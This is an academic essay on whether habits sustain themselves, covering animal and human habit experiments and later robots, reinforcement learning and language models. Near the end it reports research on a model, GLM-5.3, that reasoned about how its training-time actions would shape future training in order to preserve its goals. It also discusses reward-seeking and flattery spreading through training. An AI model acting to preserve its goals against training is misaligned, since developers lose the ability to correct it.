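In people, extra training has mostly failed to reduce sensitivity to devaluation. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which it did not. Two of these were attempts to replicate the one published study that had found the effect. *Experimental habit formation using smartphone applications* describes another attempt, which used prolonged training in daily life and also found no robust difference. The paper questions whether devaluation can be a definitive measure of habit.

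Results outside this kind of experiment are mixed. Buyalskaya and colleagues describe a study in which people kept eating stale popcorn, but only in circumstances that cued the habit, such as watching a film or eating with their usual hand. In their own data, gymgoers whose visits were more predictable responded less to a programme to increase attendance, but they found no evidence of insensitivity to changes in reward. They also mention an experiment in which rats trained for 60 days pressed faster and more often than rats trained for 20, but were no less sensitive to devaluation. Apparently, an act can become more automatic without becoming less responsive to its results.

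These failures do little to weaken the enactive account, because the test measures insensitivity to goals, not self-maintenance. A vinyl record keeps playing whether or not anyone wants to hear it, but it does not maintain itself. Conversely, the walker's stride might sustain itself through use even though he stops when he reaches the office and hurries when he is late. Habits can also be flexible in how they achieve a result. Huffermann recalls that the Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein filmed blacksmiths in the 1920s and found that their hammers followed much the same path from blow to blow while the angles of the men's joints varied.

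Experimenters usually withhold the food while they count presses, so that the rat can't discover by pressing that it no longer likes the result. They also keep the test short. The test therefore shows how past training affects the rat, but reveals little about what each further press does to the habit, which is what an enactivist would most like to know.

### Old habits beneath new ones

If the experimenters leave the rat at the lever and continue to withhold food, it gradually stops pressing. Psychologists call this extinction. It is a problem for the claim that use strengthens a habit, because the rat may press many times while the habit weakens. An enactivist can reply that the habit is the whole cycle of pressing, finding food and eating, which the experimenters have broken. This reply fits the definition of habit as a pattern of coordination with the surroundings. But it implies that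 enacting a habit sustains it only if the usual result follows, and here the usual result is a reward.

Extinction doesn't erase a habit. Ivan Pavlov found that dogs that had stopped salivating to a signal often started again after a rest, which is called spontaneous recovery. A change of place can also bring a response back, which is called renewal. In 2011, Mark Bouton and colleagues reported experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food in one chamber and stopped pressing in another, where it no longer produced food. The rats pressed again when they were returned to the first chamber, although there was still no food. Pressing also returned when rats were moved to a third chamber, or when they had learned and stopped in one chamber and were then tested in a different one.

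Bouton's explanation is that the animal retains the old learning but also learns that the response isn't rewarded in the current setting. This new learning depends more on the setting than the old learning does. If human habits work the same way, the walker may still have his old stride after a month in stiff shoes. Putting the soft pair back on would restore the old feel of the pavement, and he might need far less than a week to readjust.

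Skills can also survive without practice. In 2013, Déborah Nourrit-Lucas and colleagues reported on five people who had learned to move from side to side on a ski simulator ten years earlier. They recovered their way of coordinating the movement on the first trial. People who learn resuscitation, however, can lose much of the skill within months. Continuous movements such as cycling generally survive disuse better than procedures made up of separate steps. This is inconvenient for enactivists, because their best examples of habits are continuous loops of movement and sensation, which seem to be among the habits least dependent on practice.

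The evidence on everyday habits is less clear. Edgren, Baretta and Inauen (2024), in *The temporal trajectories of habit decay in daily life*, followed 194 people who were trying to weaken a habit of sitting, snacking, drinking alcohol or smoking. The participants rated how automatic the habit was every day for 12 weeks. The researchers could estimate when the decline levelled off in only 42 cases, where it took 1 to 65 days, typically about 10. Some people's habits weakened gradually while they refrained from the act, but others reported no change despite refraining.

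The figure of 10 days is hard to compare with Lally's 66 because the studies used different procedures. Edgren and colleagues also doubt the shortest times, since a habit that took years to form is unlikely to fade in a day. Participants may partly have been reporting how often they had performed the act lately. Also, 58 per cent of them chose to replace the old behaviour with a new one, so the study did not isolate the effect of disuse.

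A later trial by Edgren, Baretta and Inauen (2026), *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength*, compared replacement with other methods. It randomly assigned 313 people with a snacking habit to replace the snack with something else, resist the urge, keep snacks out of reach, or receive no strategy, as a control. The researchers expected replacement to work best because it teaches a new response to the old cue, whereas the other methods may leave the old habit intact. Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, likewise argues that different ways of disrupting a habit have different implications for whether people stop for good.

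Habit strength fell in every group, including the control group. It fell faster in the first week among people with a strategy, but Edgren and colleagues found no evidence that replacement worked better than the alternatives. If habits disappeared only when a competitor outweighed them, replacement should have had an advantage. However, participants did not follow the instructions consistently, and a habit rated weaker at home might still return in another setting. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the old habits faded or were hidden.

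### What masking means for precariousness

Evidence from animals and motor skills suggests that new learning masks many old habits rather than erasing them. This is a problem for the claim that habits are precarious, since a habit that returns after ten years seems to persist without being enacted, at least on a timescale that matters to most of a person's activities. The original iterant deformable sensorimotor medium similarly loses habits mainly when newer ones outweigh them.

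One reply is that other activities maintained the pattern. People who aren't using a ski simulator still balance, turn and shift their weight, which may exercise many of the same connections and muscles. If so, the pattern would depend on a network of habits, though not on its own repetition. This would suit pluralists, who attribute norms mainly to networks, but they would have to show that the skill fades when people also give up these other activities.

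Monists offer the simpler explanation that a dormant skill can persist without practice, but not without the metabolism that renews the connections between neurons. If most long-lasting habits are like this, their persistence is further evidence that they depend on the body and gives little support to a separate kind of autonomy.

Pluralists could also locate the precariousness in how habits are organised. Someone might still be able to cook, cycle and play the piano but lose the routine that gave each activity its time and place, and might then no longer move easily from one to another. This is closer to what Barandiaran means by losing the capacity to behave. Durable skills would then be weaker evidence against the enactive account, but the account would depend on evidence about how whole routines break down.

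### When people move

Moving house or changing workplace disrupts many routines without necessarily harming anyone's health. In 2005, Wendy Wood and colleagues reported that students who transferred to a new university tended to keep their habits of exercising, reading the newspaper and watching television if the setting remained similar. If the setting changed, their behavior depended more on their intentions.

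In 2016, Bas Verplanken and Deborah Roy tested whether a move also makes habits easier to change. They studied 800 people, half of whom had moved in the previous six months, and encouraged some of them to adopt greener behaviour. The encouragement worked better for recent movers, and the advantage seemed to last for about three months after moving. Edgren and colleagues cite Ian Walker and colleagues' study of an office relocation, in which the old commuting habit weakened gradually over four weeks while a new one grew.

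A habit's dependence on its surroundings fits the enactive view that the surroundings are part of the habit. But associationists expect the same result, since moving home removes the cues that trigger the old responses. Buyalskaya and colleagues note that a move also changes prices and opportunities, and researchers have not settled whether these changes or the lost cues matter more. For example, a person may stop driving to work just because the new flat is next to a station.

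A disrupted habit is not necessarily lost. If the commuter moved back and soon drove to work without thinking, the habit would only have been dormant. *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment* suggests that very strong habits might also move to new contexts more easily, although its data concern habits that were still forming.

### Does disturbing one habit disturb others?

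The prediction that matters most for a network of habits, that a change in one affects others, has the least evidence. Lally and colleagues and, in 2024, Edgren and colleagues followed only one habit per person, so they could not tell whether a change in it affected the person's other habits. Studies of people who move do cover several habits, but a move changes the setting of each one directly. Kohler's distorting goggles likewise alter vision for every activity at once. Habits that break down together may therefore share a cause rather than depend on one another.

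In 2015, Eric Thrailkill and Mark Bouton reported on rats that had learned two-step sequences. When one signal came on, a rat might press a lever, which turned on a second signal, and then pull a chain to get food. The experimenters extinguished the first response without giving the rats a chance to make the second. When they tested the second response by itself, it had also weakened. In rats that had learned two such sequences, extinguishing one first response weakened only the second response in the same sequence. Presenting the first signal without letting the rats respond did not weaken the second response.

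In a companion study published the following year, Thrailkill and Bouton also found the reverse effect, in which extinguishing the second response weakened the first. So two learned acts can depend on each other in a specific way, and the dependence involves acting, not just seeing a cue, as the enactive account predicts. But Thrailkill and Bouton explain it by association, in which one response can call the other to mind while the animal is learning not to respond. Their results also don't show that the two acts sustain each other during normal use. Comparable evidence is scarce for human habits such as walking, cooking and playing an instrument.

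### An experiment that could separate the accounts

To tell the accounts apart, experimenters would need to vary whether habits form a closed loop while keeping practice, cues and rewards the same. Suppose people use a motorised handle to push, turn, lift and then drop a ball on a screen. For the loop group, the ball stays where it lands, so each drop determines where the next push begins. For the chain group, the computer places the ball before each push. It copies the starting positions from a partner in the loop group, so both people push from the same places, equally often and at the same times. Everyone receives the same flat fee.

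Once the movements are steady, the experimenters make dropping harder by changing how the handle responds during that step only. They then measure pushing, turning and lifting, both in the game and separately.

If only cues, repetition and payment matter, as on an associationist account, the disturbance should affect these three movements equally in both groups. The chain group is a necessary comparison because associations could spread the disturbance from dropping to lifting even without a loop. If closure itself makes a difference, the loop group's other movements should be disturbed more, and should then change in ways that help the whole cycle run again. If the experimenters introduced the disturbance too gradually for people to notice, these changes would be harder to attribute to a conscious plan.

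A second stage could test precariousness. For three months, half the participants would not use the handle, and the other half would learn a rival game on it. If disuse weakens the old pattern, it should deteriorate even in the group that didn't use the handle. If a rival game mainly masks the pattern, the group that learned one should do badly at first when the original screen and handle settings return, then recover quickly. Experimenters would also have to record what participants did during the three months, since other activities might maintain the pattern.

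An associationist could still explain a difference between the groups by saying that people find it rewarding to keep a cycle going. To test this, the experimenters could ask participants how much they enjoyed each version and let them choose between versions for small payments. If enjoyment and choice predicted who repaired the cycle, reward would be a good explanation. If people repaired the cycle without preferring it, the associationist would need other evidence of the reward, and the enactive explanation would have the advantage.

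## Whether robots and trained neural networks have self-sustaining habits

Experiments on how habits fade would be easier with machines than with people. An engineer can switch a robot off for three months, so that it does nothing else in the meantime, and compare it with a copy that kept practising. Machines also matter to the dispute about where norms come from, because pluralists need an example of a self-sustaining network of habits without metabolism, and a machine with such a network would be one.

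### Habits in place of a metabolism

In *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), Julian Kiverstein, Michael Kirchhoff and Tom Froese ask how engineers could build an agent that is the source of its own values, needs and goals. They connect this question to an old problem in AI. When the doorbell rings, any of the thousands of facts a household robot has stored could be relevant to what it should do, and it can't check them all. In their view, organisms avoid this problem because their needs already make some things matter more than others.

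In 2009, Froese and Tom Ziemke proposed that artificial agents should maintain themselves under precarious conditions and steer away from the limits of their viability. Engineers have found it hard to build a machine that physically produces itself. Kiverstein and colleagues therefore take up Di Paolo's suggestion of a robot with a way of life, to which things would matter insofar as they helped or hindered its habits. *Agents of Habit* (Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese, 2020) presents a similar idea as a refinement of the artificial-life approach to AI. Such a robot might not be much use to its owner, however, because the owner's tasks would matter to it only if they affected its habits.

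Kiverstein and colleagues hope to model the robot with the free energy principle, a mathematical theory on which organisms stay in the states they expect to be in by minimising a quantity called free energy. The mathematics also fits two synchronised pendulums hanging from one beam, so Kiverstein and colleagues add that an agent must choose actions by the free energy it expects to result. Critics object that the mathematics treats the agent and its surroundings symmetrically, and that a system that returns to a steady state retains no trace of its history, whereas habits are products of history. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that a system can keep moving between temporary patterns without settling into any of them, but they know of no such model of sensorimotor autonomy.

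Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, describes a more direct method. The designer gives a robot internal variables, such as energy and temperature, each with a preferred range, and sets its reward to

r = r_task − λc

where c grows as the variables leave their ranges, and λ determines how much this counts. Candia-Rivera suggests that success at a task might then be unable to make up for serious internal trouble, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. If a task earns 10, overheating costs 4 and λ is 1, the robot still gains 6 by overheating. The designer has to choose the ranges, the penalties and λ, and so decides how much the robot's condition matters. With self-sustaining habits, nobody would have to specify in advance which states the robot should preserve.

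### Whether the designer's rule does the sustaining

A sceptic can reply that the designer has only moved the instructions to another part of the program. Egbert and Barandiaran wrote the rule by which the iterant deformable sensorimotor medium strengthens nodes when the robot revisits them. Their rule therefore seems to sustain a habit, rather than the habit sustaining itself.

But the rule applies equally to every habit. If a designer hopes that a robot will approach a lamp and it develops a habit of avoiding the lamp instead, the rule will maintain the avoidance just as well. Rewarding the robot for approaching the lamp would have decided which behaviour could last, whereas this rule only makes it possible for some behaviour to last. People didn't write the rules by which their synapses strengthen either, so if relying on a rule from elsewhere disqualified the robot's habits, it would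 also disqualify the walker's stride.

A monist can point out that the walker's body maintains the machinery that strengthens his synapses, while an electricity supply and a technician maintain the robot's. This difference is real, but it doesn't help the sceptic, because neither habit maintains its machinery on its own.

Bishop and Nasuto's objection in *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) applies to habits in any computer. They argue that what a device computes depends on how an observer divides it into states and interprets them, so describing it as a computer doesn't give it norms of its own. They repeat John Searle's remark that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. They think adding cameras and motors doesn't change this, because the program still only manipulates symbols. In their view, consciousness depends on physical organisation grounded in metabolism, though they leave open the possibility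 of artificial consciousness.

This is a serious objection to attributing norms to Egbert and Barandiaran's robots, which exist only in simulation. It has less force against a physical robot, because the robot's movements would change the charges in its memory chips, and those charges would change how it moved, whatever anyone took them to stand for. A habit could then sustain itself without an observer. That wouldn't settle whether losing the habit would be bad for anything, and philosophers already disagree about the same question for cells.

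### A disposition in frozen weights

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the network predicts the next piece of a text. An algorithm then compares the prediction with the actual text and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, and usually some further training on particular tasks, developers stop changing the weights and release the model for use.

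If a language model with frozen weights tends to begin its replies with a compliment, that tendency will not grow stronger with use or weaker with disuse. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) points out that nothing such a model processes after training leaves a trace in it, except that its outputs become part of its next input.

The weights last only because people keep the file, and people are more likely to keep a model they use. This creates a loop through the customers, like the loop through walkers that maintains a footpath. But customers' use preserves the whole model, including tendencies it has never shown. The compliments would survive even if nobody liked them, as long as customers found the rest of the reply useful.

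### Repetition within a conversation

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The program adds each token to the text and runs the network again, so a phrase the model has just written can affect what it writes next. In 2019, Ari Holtzman and colleagues reported that a language model gave a repeated phrase a higher probability with each repetition, so it could get stuck repeating itself. Developers have made such loops rarer, but a model that has answered five questions with lists is still likely to answer the sixth with one.

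Within a conversation, a language model that enacts a pattern does become more likely to repeat it. If we count the text as part of the mechanism, as enactivists count the footpath, the pattern briefly maintains its own support. But the next conversation starts with the same weights and none of the old text. The pattern is closer in complexity and independence to a catchy tune than to a network of habits.

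Barandiaran and Almendros describe programs that extend the loop by letting a model keep notes. They compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on photographs and written instructions. Suppose a model works as an office assistant and every evening deletes any note it hasn't used for a week. One day, it writes a note to check every invoice twice. The note leads the model to check invoices twice, and the model keeps the note because it has used it. If a week passes without invoices, the model deletes the note and loses the habit.

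This habit is precarious and depends on being enacted, even though the weights never change. The designer may never have thought about invoices, but did tell the model to keep what it used. If the designer had told it to keep whatever saved the company money, the company's standard would have determined which habits lasted.

### Learning from one's own actions

In reinforcement learning, a program lets a network act, scores the results and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. The network learns from the results of its own actions, so what it does now affects what it tends to do later. This looks more like habit formation than training on a fixed set of texts does.

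The simplest example is a policy that chooses between two actions, A and B. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability. This one stores a preference for each action, θ_A and θ_B, and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(A) = exp(θ_A)/(exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B))

Both preferences start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50 per cent. Suppose the policy picks A. A standard learning rule then changes the preferences by

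Δθ_A = α(R − b)(1 − P(A)) and Δθ_B = −α(R − b)P(B)

where α is the step size, R is the reward, and b is a baseline that the programmer can subtract. Let both actions always earn a reward of 1, with a step size of 1 and no baseline. After one choice of A, θ_A is 0.5 and θ_B is −0.5, so P(A) rises to about 73 per cent. If the policy picks A again, P(A) rises to about 82 per cent.

A seems to have become a habit by accident, but whether an action strengthens itself depends on the baseline b that the programmer subtracts from the reward R, even though A and B always earn the same reward. With a baseline of 1, R − b is zero and choosing A changes nothing. With a baseline of 2, choosing A lowers P(A) to 27 per cent, so enacting the habit weakens it.

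Even without a baseline, A doesn't maintain its lead on average. When P(A) is 0.73, picking A widens the gap between the preferences by 0.54, while picking B narrows it by 1.46. The average change is

0.73 × 0.54 − 0.27 × 1.46 ≈ 0

so A's lead lasts only because nothing wears it down. If the programmer also made both preferences shrink a little at each step, as programmers often do with weights, the lead would on average disappear. A precarious habit needs enactment to make up for such losses, and here it doesn't.

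Enactment matters more when the rewards differ. Suppose A earns 1 and B earns 0, again without a baseline. The gap then widens by an average of 2P(A)P(B), which is 0.5 if the policy picks A half the time but only about 0.02 if it picks A once in a hundred times, because the program can't reward A until the policy tries it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar relation for language models, in which, other things being equal, a solution's probability changes in proportion to how probable it already is. A follow-up to work at Geodesic, *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, calls such effects "rich-get-richer dynamics".

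Training can therefore strengthen an action only if it occurs, which fits the enactive definition of habit. But the reward determines which actions training strengthens, even if nobody judges each one. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes test environments in which an automatic scorer checks only whether an agent has completed its task. The standard still comes from outside the agent, because somebody decided what the scorer should check.

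Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, went further and let a small language model choose its own rewards. After each answer, the model gave a rating from 0 to 9, without any criteria, and the training program used that rating as the reward. Zhong ran this 60 times for 600 steps each, with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, but worded the request for a rating differently in half the runs. The resulting models all differed somewhat. Many claimed to have feelings, one identified itself as the Guardian Angel of China, and another said its answer deserved "a full Band 10/10".

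Zhong calls this a toy project, but it shows how much small accidents can change a system that learns from its own behaviour. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) uses the same kind of path dependence to model how individual animals come to differ. Zhong's models also came closer than usual to setting their own standard, because training changed how they rated answers as well as how they wrote them. But a model that gives itself top marks for writing that it deserves them is like the pupil in Wittgenstein's example, for whom whatever seemed right was right. The model's survival also didn't depend on the quality of its answers, since the program would have completed its 600 steps regardless.

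### When outputs become training data

A model's outputs can also influence its successors. Barandiaran and Almendros describe how DeepSeek generated about 800,000 examples of reasoning and used them to train smaller models. In Constitutional AI, a model revises its own answers according to written principles and then trains on the revisions. Text that people publish with a model's help may also end up in the next set of training data.

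A phrase that a model uses often could survive in this way for several generations. If models stopped using it, later training texts would contain less of it, and their successors would be less likely to pick it up. The phrase would then depend on use, as a footpath does. However, people choose which texts to train on, and they can remove a phrase they dislike.

It is also unclear whose habit this would be. The phrase could outlast every model that used it, and each model might work just as well without it. A pluralist could say that the habit belongs to the series of models, but would then have to explain how the series differs from a group of people who keep humming the same tune.

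### Dispositions that spread or protect themselves

In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suggests describing language models in terms of cognitive patterns, the computations that influence their actions and can gain or lose influence as training selects among them. Betley quotes the example of a pattern that makes a robot grab rubbish whenever it detects some near the middle of its view. This pattern resembles a habit as associationists understood it, but it would be a habit in the enactive sense only if grabbing rubbish helped to maintain the pattern.

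Patterns can spread in training without doing anything to maintain themselves. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain this with an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology. If T is the average level of a trait in a model's outputs, and each output's own score for the trait stays the same, then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s is an output's score and ω is the factor by which training changes its probability. Suppose that half of a model's outputs flatter the user. If training multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the share of flattering outputs rises from 50 to 60 per cent. This can happen when the reward is only for correct answers, if the flattering answers happen to be correct more often.

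Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered four-option arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When at least half of the hints in training were right, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely matched the measured changes.

A random guess would be right only a quarter of the time, so these hints were worth following in training. The tendency spread because it accompanied correct answers, and we need not suppose that it maintained itself. In a simpler simulation, Soubki and colleagues paired a trait with either high or low rewards. The trait became more common when rewards were high and rarer when they were low, although the policy enacted it in both cases.

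Teun van der Weij and colleagues have a related aim in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They developed a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common and tested it on several models and training methods. They especially want to identify pressures that favour unwanted traits, so that developers can deal with the cause.

Reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn a reward and then does it, might spread widely. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which a rare tendency to seek reward can come to dominate if training is varied enough. It might be very robust, since it could earn rewards in many different tasks. But it is a poor candidate for a norm of the model's own, because a reward-seeking model deliberately follows whatever standard the scorer applies.

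*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes something closer to self-preservation. While reviewing tests of the language model GLM-5.3, Højmark and Newman noticed that it occasionally considered how its actions would shape future models. For example, it sometimes reasoned that if it misbehaved, training might reinforce the misbehaviour. Nobody had prompted this, and the tests did not mention training. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that similar reasoning could preserve bad goals. Their best guess is that it developed during reinforcement learning, from elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards.

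Reasoning about how to preserve a goal is different from having a pattern of behavior that maintains itself by being enacted. The walker's stride might maintain itself for years without him thinking about it. Someone can also write reminders to protect a goal that would otherwise fade, however often they acted on it. A model could learn from its training texts how reinforcement works, and then reason about protecting its goals even when its weights were frozen and its goals were in no danger of changing.

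The two could also be combined. If the reasoning changed what a model did in training, and those actions earned rewards, the updates might make the same reasoning more likely. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and removing such passages from one copy's reasoning before it acted. If the goal and the reasoning about it survived better in the unaltered copy, pluralists would have an interesting case, because the model would be responding to a threat to its own dispositions. They would still need to show that the dispositions depended on one another and that reward alone didn't explain their persistence.

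### Enactive verdicts on language models

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are not autonomous agents. A model is not an individual in their sense, because its activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. It doesn't generate its own norms or goals. It only partly satisfies the condition of interactional asymmetry, because it is not the lasting source of its exchanges with the world. They call it a "library-that-talks", which can take part in purposeful tasks although it has no purposes.

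In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Banafsheh Rafiee and Richard Sutton ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether its standards of success come from itself. They answer no to both questions for language models. They think reinforcement learning comes closer to the enactive picture, because the agent gathers its own data and adjusts to the results, but still lacks key elements. Zhong's experiment casts doubt on their claim that language models can't evaluate their own outputs, since the models in it rated their own outputs and those ratings guided training, but it is harder to show that any model's standards are its own.

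Philosophers who explain the mind as information processing can reject these tests. As Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge, such philosophers can comfortably call language models agents, because the models draw inferences from information about the world. But the enactive conclusions also face a good objection that relies only on enactive premises.

A model's activity affects it if we consider the whole process in which it acts, trains on the results and acts again. The same is true of an assistant that rewrites its own notes. Frozen weights aren't affected by the model's activity, but a snapshot of a human brain wouldn't be affected by its own activity either.

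It also shouldn't matter that a model's goals came from its trainers. Children get many of their habits from parents and teachers, and we don't conclude that those habits can never become their own. Barandiaran himself argues against Hutto and Myin that the past affects behaviour only through the traces it has left. If a habit has norms because of how it maintains itself now, it can have them even if it began as somebody else's goal.

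This shows that enactivists shouldn't exclude language models because of their origins, but it doesn't show that current models qualify. During training, a model's actions reshape it, but an outside reward usually determines which actions last. When training ends, the reward stops, but the weights also stop changing. A pluralist would need a model that kept changing with use after people stopped scoring it. Such a model is conceivable, since researchers in continual learning study how networks can keep learning from a changing stream of data, but developers would have commercial reasons to keep steering it.

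### A checklist for trained networks

Suppose engineers built an office assistant of this kind. It would check invoices, answer letters and plan meetings, and its weights would change as it worked, without a score to guide the changes. Researchers could use four tests to look for a self-sustaining network of habits in it.

| What to test | What to do | What would count in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Decay without use | Keep the assistant running for a month without invoices or any similar task | It gets worse at checking invoices, although it has learned no rival method |
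| Upkeep through use | Give an identical copy invoices during the same month, without scores or corrections | The copy checks them as well as before |
| Compensation | Weaken the habit of checking invoices, then let the assistant continue its work | It changes what it does in ways that restore the habit, or protect the habits that rely on it |
| Interdependence | Block one habit at a time and measure the others | The habits linked to the blocked one get worse, and the links form a loop |

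A language model with frozen weights fails the test for decay. The assistant that deletes unused notes passes the tests for decay and upkeep, but only because it is instructed to keep what it uses. GLM-5.3's reasoning might contribute to compensation if it affects training.

Interdependence would be the hardest to establish, because habits in a neural network can share weights. If changing the weights for checking invoices made the assistant worse at planning meetings, the two habits might only share weights without depending on each other. Researchers would have to block a habit without altering its weights. For example, they could withhold invoices and see whether the assistant became worse at planning meetings because it had relied on the results of checking invoices.
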